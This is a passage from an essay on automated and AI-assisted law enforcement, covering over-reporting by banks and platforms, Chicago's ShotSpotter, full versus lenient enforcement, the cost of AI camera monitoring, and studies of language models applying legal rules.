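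The model fits conduct that people can easily disguise or alter. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the same reasoning to competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. The model fits speeding much less well, because a driver can't invent a new way to exceed 30mph. There was no obvious threshold in Fresno's water limits either, since even the loosest limit saved a little water. The argument is also theoretical, so a particular regulator can't use it to work out how much investment would be enough.

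### Twenty-one million reports of child abuse

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, over 99% of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

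Most reports involved users outside the United States. NCMEC could link 1.9 million of them to individual US states, about 5,200 a day. Worldwide, it escalated more than 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Many of the other reports contain real abuse pictures that have circulated for years, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent were unique. But someone has to sort through the old pictures to find the new one of a child who is still in danger. NCMEC's staff label files as they review them, and its software then recognises copies, so analysts can concentrate on new material.

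Some reports are no use to investigators. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data, without any information about an offender or victim that police could act on. More than 10% of all company reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence happened.

NCMEC's figures don't show how many usable reports the police leave uninvestigated, but there is some testimony about the burden of handling reports. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash" at a trial in March 2026. Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law for the excess. That explanation clearly serves Meta's interests, but it is plausible because a company has more to fear from missing a report than from sending a useless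 one.

### Banks that cry wolf

Banks have a similar incentive. They must file a suspicious-activity report with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction looks like money laundering. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

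The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains how a large fine can make such reports useless. In his model, the government fines a bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. The bank looks for warning signs, which are right with probability δ. If a share α of all transactions is laundering, the chance that a transaction with warning signs is laundering is:

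αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

With α at 1% and δ at 90%, that chance is 8.3%. For a transaction without warning signs, it is only 0.11%.

Now suppose a report costs the bank $200 to file, and the government would discover one in ten unreported cases of laundering. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting an ordinary-looking transaction costs the bank an average of $112, so it reports only the transactions with warning signs. If the fine is $5 million, the average rises to $560, so the bank reports everything. Police then get about nine times as many reports, but the share that involve laundering falls from 8.3% to 1%, which is the rate among all transactions.

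Takáts therefore recommends smaller fines, and perhaps a fee for each report. This differs from Becker's case for very large fines because the bank is reporting crime, not committing it, and a bigger fine makes its reports less informative.

American experience up to 2006 seemed to fit the model. Fines and reports had increased while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, even though the amount of laundering was stable, according to estimates Takáts cites. Fines have since grown a great deal. The $50 million that AmSouth Bank paid in 2004 was large at the time, but in fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties on three businesses.

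By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after official inspections, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Pressure can be useful if banks have been reporting too little, so the growth in American reports doesn't by itself show that banks are filing needless ones.

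It's also hard to say how many of the American reports go to waste. Law enforcement agencies using FinCEN's portal looked at only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened began with a filing from a bank or other business, but IRS investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases. The reports seem more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones, and the database can be worth having even if most reports are never read. But a bank's compliance staff still have to write every report as though somebody will read it.

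### Seventy gunshot alerts a day

In Chicago, too many gunfire alerts delayed the police response to other crimes. The alerts came from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire. A company employee checks each recording before an alert goes out. Chicago sent officers to every alert, with the same priority as its most urgent 911 calls.

*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) estimates how this affected people who called 911. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts got the system at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so the researchers could compare changes in districts with and without it. Police responded to about 70 alerts a day across the city, which took around 75 hours of officers' time.

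In districts with ShotSpotter, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to find an officer for an urgent 911 call. Officers arrived about two minutes later, and an arrest became 9% less likely. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty, as we'd expect if the alerts were using up their time. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun-related arrests or victimisation.

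The estimate for arrivals is less certain than the one for dispatches, because about 45% of arrival times are missing. The results also became inconsistent when the researchers left out the districts that never had the system, but they held up under nearly all the other checks.

A correct gunshot alert can still send police to a scene where they find nothing. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) reports that Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police reported evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. ShotSpotter claimed 97% accuracy, based on customer feedback. Both figures could be right if people often fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. But customer feedback is a poor way to count errors, because an officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the noise was a gunshot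 or a firework.

Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. Urgent response times then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that previously had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* objects that this compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls, and that the season probably matters more in high-crime areas. Robert Vargas, who wrote the UChicago report, acknowledged that it wasn't meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Topper and Ferrazares provide much better evidence because they compared districts over the same dates.

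### What institutions do with too many flags

If the agency in the first example can afford only five reviewers, they can check 11,000 of its 29,300 flags. If they picked flags at random, they would find about 3,600 breaches. If they had a perfect ranking of which flags were most likely to be breaches, they would find all 9,500, so a good ranking can be worth as much as several extra staff.

Review teams in 94 American federal court districts already pick out the bank reports worth pursuing and assign them to an agency, according to the IRS. Chicago could have ranked its gunshot alerts too, by whether somebody had also called 911. Police there were far more likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest when somebody had, according to police data obtained by South Side Weekly. But earlier research suggests that people report only about 12% of gunfire, so waiting for a call would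 have meant ignoring most of the shots that the city had bought the system to detect.

The agency should still check a few hundred cases at random. Otherwise it would learn nothing about the cases it ranks low, as in the model by Che and colleagues.

A cheaper option is to penalise everybody the software flags and review only contested cases. If a tenth of the wrongly accused contest their penalties and nobody else does, staff hear 1,980 appeals. At the earlier pace, one reviewer could handle them instead of 13, but 17,820 people would pay penalties they don't owe. This can be tolerable for speed cameras, where the readings are usually accurate and the fines fairly small. It was disastrous in Michigan, where the MiDAS system accused people of fraud.

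Settlement offers save work in a similar way. A discount for quick payment, like the one Hertz offered, closes the case before anyone examines it. The enforcer gets its money but never learns whether the flag was right, so it can't use the case to improve the software.

Institutions can also ask for fewer reports. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measured success by the volume of policies and reports. If Takáts is right, permission to file fewer reports won't be enough to reduce filing while a single missed case can still bring an enormous fine. Chicago went further and gave up its gunshot detection tool, while keeping the laws against shootings.

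Of these methods, ranking does the least harm to innocent people, because an unreviewed flag has no consequences for them. It leaves some guilty people alone, but no more than the agency would have missed without the software.

### Why few appeals don't mean few mistakes

Agencies and companies often cite a low appeal rate as evidence that their systems are accurate. The share of penalties that appeals overturn depends on three things:

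share overturned = e × a × w

Here e is the share of penalties that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly penalised people who appeal, and w is the share of those appeals that succeed. In the running example, e is 68%. If 1% of wrongly penalised people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals overturn about 0.5% of all penalties. The agency could then report that 99.5% of its penalties stood, even though 68% of them were wrong.

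People had reasons not to contest mistakes made by Robodebt and YouTube's Content ID, such as lost payslips or sums too small to argue over, so the number of appeals isn't a reliable guide to the number of errors. Neither is the share of appeals that succeed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

A random check is much more informative. A reviewer could examine 1,000 randomly chosen uncontested penalties in less than half a year, which would give the error rate to within about three percentage points. The reviewer would need better evidence than the software had, because checking a Robodebt against the same averaged income would only have repeated the mistake.

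### When software writes the appeals

Penalising people first and reviewing later saves labour only if most of them don't appeal. A chatbot can now turn a penalty notice into a formal appeal in a minute or two. If everyone in the example appealed, the agency would again need 13 reviewers, and probably more, since hearing an appeal usually takes longer than checking a flag.

Courts and tribunals are already dealing with AI-written claims, though the best-documented cases aren't appeals against automated penalties. In Deysel v Electra Lift Co., decided in August 2025, Australia's Fair Work Commission dismissed a claim a man had prepared with ChatGPT. He had filed it about two and a half years after his job ended, well past the 21-day deadline. The commission has linked a recent rise in its caseload partly to AI tools.

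AI can also make each document slower to check. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 legal authorities cited didn't exist. The claimant had used AI tools for the research, and his solicitor hadn't verified it. A chatbot can invent a case in seconds, but the other side and the judge have to search for it before they can be sure it isn't real.

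These examples probably make AI-written claims look worse than they are. A judge has a reason to mention ChatGPT when a claim is hopeless or a citation is false, but nobody may ever know that it drafted a good appeal. Some of the extra appeals will come from people who were right but couldn't write a formal letter on their own, or couldn't write one in English.

Tribunals could discourage weak appeals by charging a fee, much as Takáts would charge banks for reports. If the fee were refunded to everyone who won, it would deter people with weak cases more than people with strong ones. But someone whose benefits have just stopped may not be able to pay it.

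## Should rules written for loose enforcement be fully enforced?

Even if an agency could check every flag and hear every appeal, so that it never penalised an innocent person, it would still have to decide whether to penalise every breach it found. Speed limits and parking rules date from a time when no agency could penalise every breach. Some lawyers argue that full enforcement would turn these into different and much harsher rules. Others reply that a rule is unfair if it is enforced only against the people an official happens to pick.

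### Did lawmakers assume leniency?

Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators probably wrote most laws expecting enforcement to take a lot of work. A legislature that expected police to catch one speeder in a thousand could set a high fine, knowing that few people would pay it often.

This is hard to prove for any particular law, because legislators rarely record how many offenders they expect to escape. Stigler found so little consistency among American penalties that many lawmakers may never have thought about that number. The argument also gives more reason to lower a penalty than to let people ignore the rule. Fresno's council, for example, weakened the limits and fines but kept its three-night watering schedule.

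Old laws leave out details that matter once a machine enforces them. Speed limit laws don't normally specify whether somebody who speeds for ten minutes has committed one offence or hundreds. This didn't matter when an officer with a radar gun took one reading and wrote one ticket.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay and three colleagues, including Hartzog, published an experiment on how programmers fill such gaps. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits on the route. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone and had two weeks to write a program to find violations and issue mock tickets.

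*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, describes an experiment in which, for the same journey, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Under the strictest approach, a typical driver could get over 500 tickets in an hour, on a route with at most two police cars and often none.

The groups' differing instructions probably explain part of the spread. One group had to apply the letter of the law, while another also received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. But the programmers had to make choices that the speed limit didn't settle, such as whether to treat a run of high readings as one offence. A program with no tolerance could fine a driver who was trying to obey, because the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

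According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Automation moves discretion from the officer, who deals with one driver at a time, to the programmer, whose choices apply to everyone the system monitors. Those choices are at least easier to inspect, because anyone who can read the code can find them. The researchers wanted such code to be open to inspection and proposed a body to set standards for it.

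A real agency should do better than students with no legal training, but adding lawyers may help less than you'd expect. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool for advising debtors. Six of the teams included a law student. The text covers three kinds of debt, and a correct tool had to consider each one separately. Only two tools did, one from a team with a law student and one from a team without.

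The same text lets courts cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Five of the six teams with a law student replaced the judges' vague tests of hardship with stricter ones that were easier to code. Many of the law students used the federal poverty line in place of a "minimal standard of living", although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the law students would. These were students in an experiment, but any agency that has to turn a vague rule into code faces the same pressure to find a clear cut-off, so automation could tighten a rule without anyone intending it.

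### Rules that fit a case badly

Plato wrote in the *Statesman* that no law can prescribe what is best for everybody, because people and their actions differ too much. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives the example of a driver who is speeding because his wife's waters have just broken. An officer who stops the car can see the reason at once, but a speed camera can't detect it.

Courts may excuse people who break a rule to prevent something worse, so a driver with a good reason can still contest a camera ticket. But he has to do it weeks later, in writing and with evidence, which favours people who are good at dealing with officials.

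One remedy is to have a person review each case before the penalty goes out. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva personally approved every red-light camera ticket and rejected about 20% of the cases the camera company sent. Hartzog and colleagues offer this as an example of human judgement in an automated system. However, most of the reasons Silva gave were blurred photographs, drivers he couldn't identify and large vehicles blocking the view. Rejecting cases for these reasons is error checking, which full enforcement would also need, so it isn't evidence that reviewers show mercy.

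A quick review of each notice needn't take much staff time. Miami-Dade's school cameras issued about 31,600 notices a month, and spending one minute on each would take about 530 hours, or roughly three full-time officers. The harder problem is that the footage doesn't show why somebody was speeding. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when they suspect it has gone wrong. Karanicolas (2024) therefore considers a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, was written for the US government's Administrative Conference, which studies how federal agencies work.

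Custers suggests a "comply or explain" rule for enforcement officers. Officers would normally enforce the law, but could make an exception if they recorded the reason. Software could then compare the exceptions to see whether officers were treating similar people alike. This would allow some mercy while making favouritism easier to spot.

### Does reform need lawbreakers?

Custers compares a legal system to a species, which needs genetic variation to adapt when its surroundings change. Lawbreaking and patchy enforcement provide the variation, because they give courts and legislators different outcomes to choose from. If technology eliminates both, officials may miss signs that a rule has become unfair. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents that could penalise even the most minor breaches. Custers wants officers and judges to be able to decide when not to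 enforce the law, but he doesn't propose a legal right to break it, which he calls an oxymoron.

His main example is blasphemy. Many Western countries stopped prosecuting it in the 1970s and 1980s, and many have since repealed their laws against it. This fits the theory, but religion's declining influence could explain both changes. Leaving a law unenforced can also help it survive, since few people have a reason to fight it. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, a few months after prosecutors charged a man under it for burning a Quran, the first blasphemy charge there in decades.

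Sometimes a legal challenge to a rule depends on the rule being enforced. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton then defied the ban by opening a birth control clinic. The state arrested and prosecuted them, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban in their case.

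Full enforcement may threaten quiet disobedience more than open protest, where people often expect arrest. Many gay couples lived together in places where sex between men was a crime, and their neighbours gradually got used to them. If the police had detected and prosecuted every couple, far fewer people would have been free to live openly or campaign for change.

Technology that makes it impossible to break a rule goes further. If a car cannot exceed the speed limit, nobody commits an offence and no judge hears a case. Hartzog told the 2013 conference that perfect prevention would be even more problematic than perfect enforcement. That seems right for a disputed law, but few people would want to keep drunk driving possible so that the law against it could evolve.

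### When everybody has broken something

*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024) deals more with crimes than with petty fines. In a filtered dragnet, a computer searches many people's data but shows the police only those who very probably committed a particular crime, and only the relevant details. One example is matching DNA from a crime scene against a database.

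Automated searches can protect privacy better than ordinary police work, because they can clear innocent people without an officer looking into their lives. Bambauer worries that they would catch too many offenders in a country with too many criminal laws, harsh sentences and police who can choose whom to pursue. Low detection rates have protected Americans from that combination. If those rates rose sharply, the government would either convict an enormous number of people or decide whom to spare.

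If 90% of adults in a city break some minor criminal law each year, and the police can normally prove it against one in a hundred of them, an official who wants to punish a particular journalist has less than a 1% chance of finding an offense to use. Full detection would raise that chance to 90%.

The danger comes from the official's freedom to choose. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which introduces a collection of American local laws, scores enforcement discretion as highest when a law exposes many people and lets officials choose freely among them. If a law exposes as many people but requires uniform enforcement, officials have little choice. Full enforcement would stop the official from singling out the journalist, but only by punishing 90% of the city. No government could keep that up for long, so officials would start making exceptions and regain their power over her.

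Bambauer therefore proposes a trade under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts would accept much better detection if fewer acts were crimes, penalties were lighter and searches were even-handed. The changes would have to come together, because better detection alone would expose too many people to punishment, while lighter laws alone would, she expects, lead to more crime and then a backlash.

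She thinks only the Supreme Court could arrange this, and calls her plan "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. The Court's record gives little reason for optimism. In 2001 it upheld the arrest of a Texas driver for a seat belt offence that carried only a fine.

### The case for treating everyone alike

An officer who excuses an expectant father may also excuse his own friends, or stop drivers because they are Black. Defenders of discretion tend to picture an officer who uses it wisely. Dickinson borrows the economist Harold Demsetz's term "Nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of comparing an imperfect system with an ideal one instead of a realistic alternative. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that their approach often preserves the problem of unfair discretion. They cite Joh, who argues that repeated stops alienate whole communities and that replacing traffic stops with machines could change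 the nature of policing, because officers often use a minor offence as an excuse to look for something else.

The rule of law also requires officials to apply the same rules to everyone, including their own relatives. Even Custers accepts that if the gap between a rule and its enforcement becomes too wide, people may take the law less seriously and be less sure how it will be applied to them.

Automation can treat people equally under one rule while making enforcement as a whole less equal. A customer who overstays in a car park is much easier to catch than an employer who underpays staff.

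Another advantage of full enforcement is that small, certain fines can replace large, occasional ones. If 100 people park illegally, a city can fine one of them $300 or all of them $3. Both raise $300, but a $3 fine is unlikely to leave anyone unable to pay rent. Drivers in Říčany and households in Fresno also seemed to respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size.

The evidence is less consistent for more serious behaviour. Hawaii tried swift, certain punishment with people on probation, jailing them for a few days after a failed drug test instead of letting violations build up towards a long sentence. In a randomised trial there, failed tests and new arrests fell sharply. A later trial at four sites in other states found little overall difference in arrests.

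### Do voters repeal the rules that hurt them?

In his 1869 inaugural address, US president Ulysses Grant said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". Connecticut's contraception ban and Denmark's blasphemy law are fairly good examples, although a court, not voters, ended Connecticut's ban.

Voters and politicians have more often removed automated enforcement than changed the rule it enforced. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras, and in 2015 59% of voters supported banning them, though running a red light is still illegal there. Ontario's government did much the same with speed cameras. Many people who dislike these cameras presumably think the rules are reasonable, so a ban on cameras doesn't prove that voters would keep a bad rule. But it does show that painful enforcement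 doesn't always lead people to reconsider the law.

Repeal also depends on who suffers. Fresno's fines, which wealthier households complained about most, ended within about a month of the citywide rollout, while Robodebt's claims against benefit recipients continued for years. Politicians may tolerate harsh enforcement for even longer if it falls on people who can't vote, such as many immigrants.

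Even a successful campaign to repeal a law can take years. Custers cites Dutch research that found abolished laws had lasted about 25 years on average. A machine can issue many penalties in that time, and repealing a law doesn't normally refund them.

### What could governments change instead?

Lowering the fine as detection rises is the most direct answer to the complaint that lawmakers set penalties expecting them to be rarely imposed, but it means forgoing revenue. A city with 100,000 breaches a year and a $100 fine collects $100,000 if officers catch 1% of them. If cameras catch 50% and nobody changes their behaviour, it collects $5 million. It would have to cut the fine to $2 to bring revenue back to $100,000.

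The government responsible for lowering the fine is therefore often the one that gains most from keeping it high. A legislature could tie the fine to the detection rate, but someone independent would have to measure that rate, and the legislature would have to explain why a driver pays $2 if a camera catches her and $100 if an officer does. A limit of one fine per driver per day would be simpler, and would at least prevent a driver from getting 500 tickets on one commute.

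Warnings weaken deterrence less as detection improves. If officers catch one breach in 100, a person who ignores a first warning will break the rule an average of 200 times before paying anything, compared with 100 without the warning. If cameras catch 80% of breaches, the warning raises the average from 1.25 breaches to 2.5. Warnings also give people a chance to report mistakes before they owe money. They make less sense for offences that do serious harm the first time.

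Publishing tolerances would let voters see which rule officials actually enforce. But a published margin can become the new limit, which Říčany avoided by keeping its margin secret. Karanicolas recommends that agencies withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighs the public interest. A secret speed margin might meet this test, but hiding how many offences the police ignore would be harder to justify.

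Hartzog and colleagues want to keep some inefficiency on purpose. They think a government that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human effort at another, such as reviewing evidence or hearing appeals. They point to Iowa City, which drafted an ordinance allowing traffic cameras, number-plate readers and drones only if an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket in person. Requiring an officer would lose most of the savings from automation and let officers choose whom to ticket again. If the city only wanted fewer penalties, it could choose by lottery among the breaches its cameras detected, though a small fine for everyone caught would be fairer still.

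Karanicolas also wants agencies to publish their risk assessments, audit their pilots and retire systems that don't work well enough. Canada has required risk assessments for automated government decisions since 2019, with stricter duties for riskier systems. These checks can catch a badly designed system, though Karanicolas warns that risk assessments are less effective for harm to individuals and unforeseen problems. A system could pass every check and still enforce a rule more strictly than the public wants.

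Requiring a new vote before an old rule is automated would address that problem without guessing what earlier lawmakers had assumed. Legislators would need good information, though, since Fresno's council had approved the limit that later caused many complaints. An agency could first run its system for a few months without penalties and publish how many people it would have fined, how much they would have owed and where they lived. Legislators could then adjust the limit or the fine before voting. If they concluded from the figures that the rule was bad, they could repeal it before the system fined anyone.

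This seems the best of these remedies for old rules that many people break, but it would delay enforcement against people who cause real harm. It would also let well-organised groups try to protect themselves. Employers, for example, could lobby legislators to vote down automatic checks for unpaid wages.

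## Which rules could AI agents make cheap to enforce?

To find out whether a restaurant chain underpays its cooks, a labour inspector has to read rosters, payslips and contracts, work out the legal minimum for each shift and compare it with what the chain paid. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could do most of this work if it had the documents. A camera can't do it, and neither can a tax computer that compares yearly totals, because the totals can agree even if the chain never paid overtime.

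Suppose the chain has 200 workers and pays them every two weeks. An inspector who spends two minutes on each of the year's 5,200 payslips needs about 173 hours. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. If each payslip and its matching roster come to 1,000 tokens and the price is $5 per million tokens, the agent can read the whole year's records for $26. Reading everything ten times to catch its own mistakes would cost $260, about as much as one day of the inspector's time.

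### What agents add to cameras and databases

Cameras and databases work best when a breach shows up as a number or a match. AI agents can also use records that weren't designed for computers, such as a builder's drawings, a lease or a chain of emails. They can combine different kinds of records, for example by checking timesheets that end at eleven against a burglar alarm log that shows staff locked up at midnight. They can then draft the notice or the case file and attach the relevant passages.

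Agents can also try to apply standards, such as a duty to take "reasonable care". Many standards have been expensive to enforce because they require paying a person to judge each case.

Private contracts could also become cheaper to enforce. Today a small business might write off a $200 loss because complaining would take an afternoon. *Superintelligence and Law* gives the example of an AI agent that buys market data for a start-up and never receives it. The agent could demand a refund or, if the law allowed, sue.

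### Where is the evidence?

AI agents lower the cost of reading documents, so they should make the biggest difference for rules whose breaches are already recorded in documents the enforcer can obtain.

| Rules | What would show a breach | Likely effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, tolls, copyright in known recordings | Sensor readings or matching files | Small, because detection is already cheap |
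| Building permits | Drawings and forms the builder must submit | Large before construction, small afterwards |
| Minimum pay and overtime | Payslips, rosters, messages | Large if the agency can obtain honest records |
| Company accounts | Invoices, ledgers, bank statements | Large, though proving intent still takes people |
| Pollution permits | Monitoring reports and physical samples | Large for the reports, small for the sampling |
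| Cash wages, faulty wiring behind a wall | Witnesses or a site visit | Small |

Building permits are the easiest of these to automate because the applicant hands over the documents and wants a quick answer. An agent can check whether a staircase on a drawing is wide enough, but not whether the builder followed the drawing.

The person under suspicion usually writes the wage records and accounts. If an employer makes staff clock off before they clean the kitchen, the timesheets will show no violation, and the employer could use its own AI agent to keep false records consistent. Records from somebody with no reason to lie, such as a bank or an alarm company, are therefore better evidence, as they are in tax enforcement, but the agency needs the legal power to demand them.

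An agent could read ten years of a factory's pollution monitoring reports and notice that the same readings appear every March. That would be a good reason to send somebody to take a sample, but taking the sample would cost as much as before.

### What would it cost to watch every camera?

Cameras record some activity that never appears in documents, but agencies have never had enough people to watch every camera. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch them. He assumed that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that a model processes one frame from each every ten seconds, using 1,000 tokens per frame at 10 cents per million tokens.

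Frames per camera: 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 a year

Tokens per camera: 3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion

Cost per camera: 3,153.6 million tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315

Cost of 100 million cameras: about $31.5 billion a year

Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, but it is plausible. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that the country would have 85 million by 2021.

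Patel's price is a little low because it counts only input tokens. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, appears to list Llama 4 Scout, an inexpensive model that accepts images, at $0.18 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens. Answering "no breach" in five tokens for each frame would add about $9 per camera, while writing a 100-token description of each frame would add $186.

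| Assumptions | Per camera, per year | All cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout's input price | $568 | $56.8 billion |
| The same, with 100 tokens written per frame | $754 | $75.4 billion |
| Patel's price, one frame a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| Patel's price, one frame every ten minutes | $5.26 | $526 million |

How often the model needs to process a frame depends on the rule. At one frame every ten seconds, a car going 30mph travels about 134 metres between frames, so it could cross the whole picture without being recorded. A fight or a theft could also be missed. One frame every ten minutes would be enough to find an abandoned car or building work without a permit, and would cost a sixtieth as much. A simple motion detector could also skip frames where nothing has changed.

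The number of tokens per frame depends on how much detail the model needs. A thousand may be enough to detect a van blocking a fire exit but too few to read its number plate from across a car park.

Nobody could have bought this much computing at the listed price when Patel wrote. The plan needs about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, roughly twenty times what Google said it was processing across its products in October 2025. But few enforcers want to monitor every camera in the country. On Patel's assumptions, a city with 1,000 cameras would pay $315,000 a year, roughly the pay of a few officers.

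Patel also assumes, without giving a source, that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. At that rate, the national bill would be about $3 million by 2030. If the price fell only threefold a year, the bill would be about $390 million, or less than $4 a camera. Even this much more cautious assumption supports Patel's main point that cost won't protect people from being watched for long.

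The estimate leaves out most of the steps needed to get from an image to a penalty. Somebody has to send the video from each camera to the model, identify the person in it and prove the breach. With 315 trillion frames a year, one false alarm per million frames would produce about 864,000 false alarms a day, which would overwhelm the people checking them.

The government would also need access to the footage, since shops, offices and householders own many of the cameras. A shop can choose to hand over its footage, and police can buy some kinds of data. Patel goes too far in writing that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a third party, because in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records.

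### Do models apply rules the way people do?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had already been used in an experiment with 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had. Rewording GPT-4o's instructions didn't change this.

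Newer models were even more consistent. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked models which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while human judges made some factual and legal mistakes. A mistake here meant a departure from the law as written, so where the law is a flexible standard, some of those judges may have been using the discretion it gave them.

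An enforcer that ignores sympathy and never misapplies the rule would greatly improve the enforcement of overtime pay, but it would be much less welcome for minor offences that officers often forgive. If lawmakers want an agent to excuse a driver who is rushing to hospital, they will probably have to write the exception down.

In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner doubted that AI would replace judges soon, partly because a model can produce a plausible legal argument that isn't the real basis for its decision. This matters for penalties too, because someone who gets a notice needs to know the actual reason for the penalty to contest it.

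Models are less reliable when a case depends on a vague word. Jonathan Choi reworded each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the wording (*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, 2025, as described in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, *Prompting from the bench*, 2026).

Purushothama and colleagues then ran a broader test with 138 insurance disputes. One was over whether a satnav that broke in a crash counted as a car "accessory". They put each dispute to 14 openly available models and GPT-4 in nine ways, for example by asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". Small changes like this could reverse the answer. At best, the models' answers matched those of 1,338 Americans moderately well.

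The test measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", so the models couldn't reason first. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models that reason before answering may be steadier, but the test can't show whether they are.

The choice of model can matter as much as the rule's wording. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can get full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The question asked for advice and had no single correct answer, so the results don't show that either model misapplies the law. But an agency that switched models could end up enforcing the same vague standard quite differently.

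These findings fit together fairly well, because models can be extremely consistent when the law gives a clear answer and still be erratic when it doesn't. By late 2026 companies had released stronger models than any tested here. Better reasoning should reduce plain mistakes, but it may help less with words like "accessory", which people also interpret differently. An agency could give the model each case in several wordings and send the case to a person whenever the answers differed.

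Some evidence suggests that models can learn how ordinary people apply a standard such as reasonableness. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) compared people and models across more than 10,000 simulated judgements of reasonableness. Some models reproduced patterns in people's answers, including a tendency to give more weight to social norms than to the cost of a precaution. That could help an agency predict whether a jury would call a shopkeeper careless, but only if the agency already knew what the shopkeeper did.

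### How training can make a model harsher

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that a model can be too strict because of the questions people answered to create its training data. They invented four sets of rules, including an office dress code and a pet policy for a block of flats, and collected 2,000 examples for each. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a breach if a participant saw any forbidden feature. Other participants read the rule and said whether the dog broke it.

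The two methods should give the same result, but the factual answers implied more violations under all four sets of rules. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for pets and school meals. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging whether someone broke a rule, because a wrong answer could harm that person.

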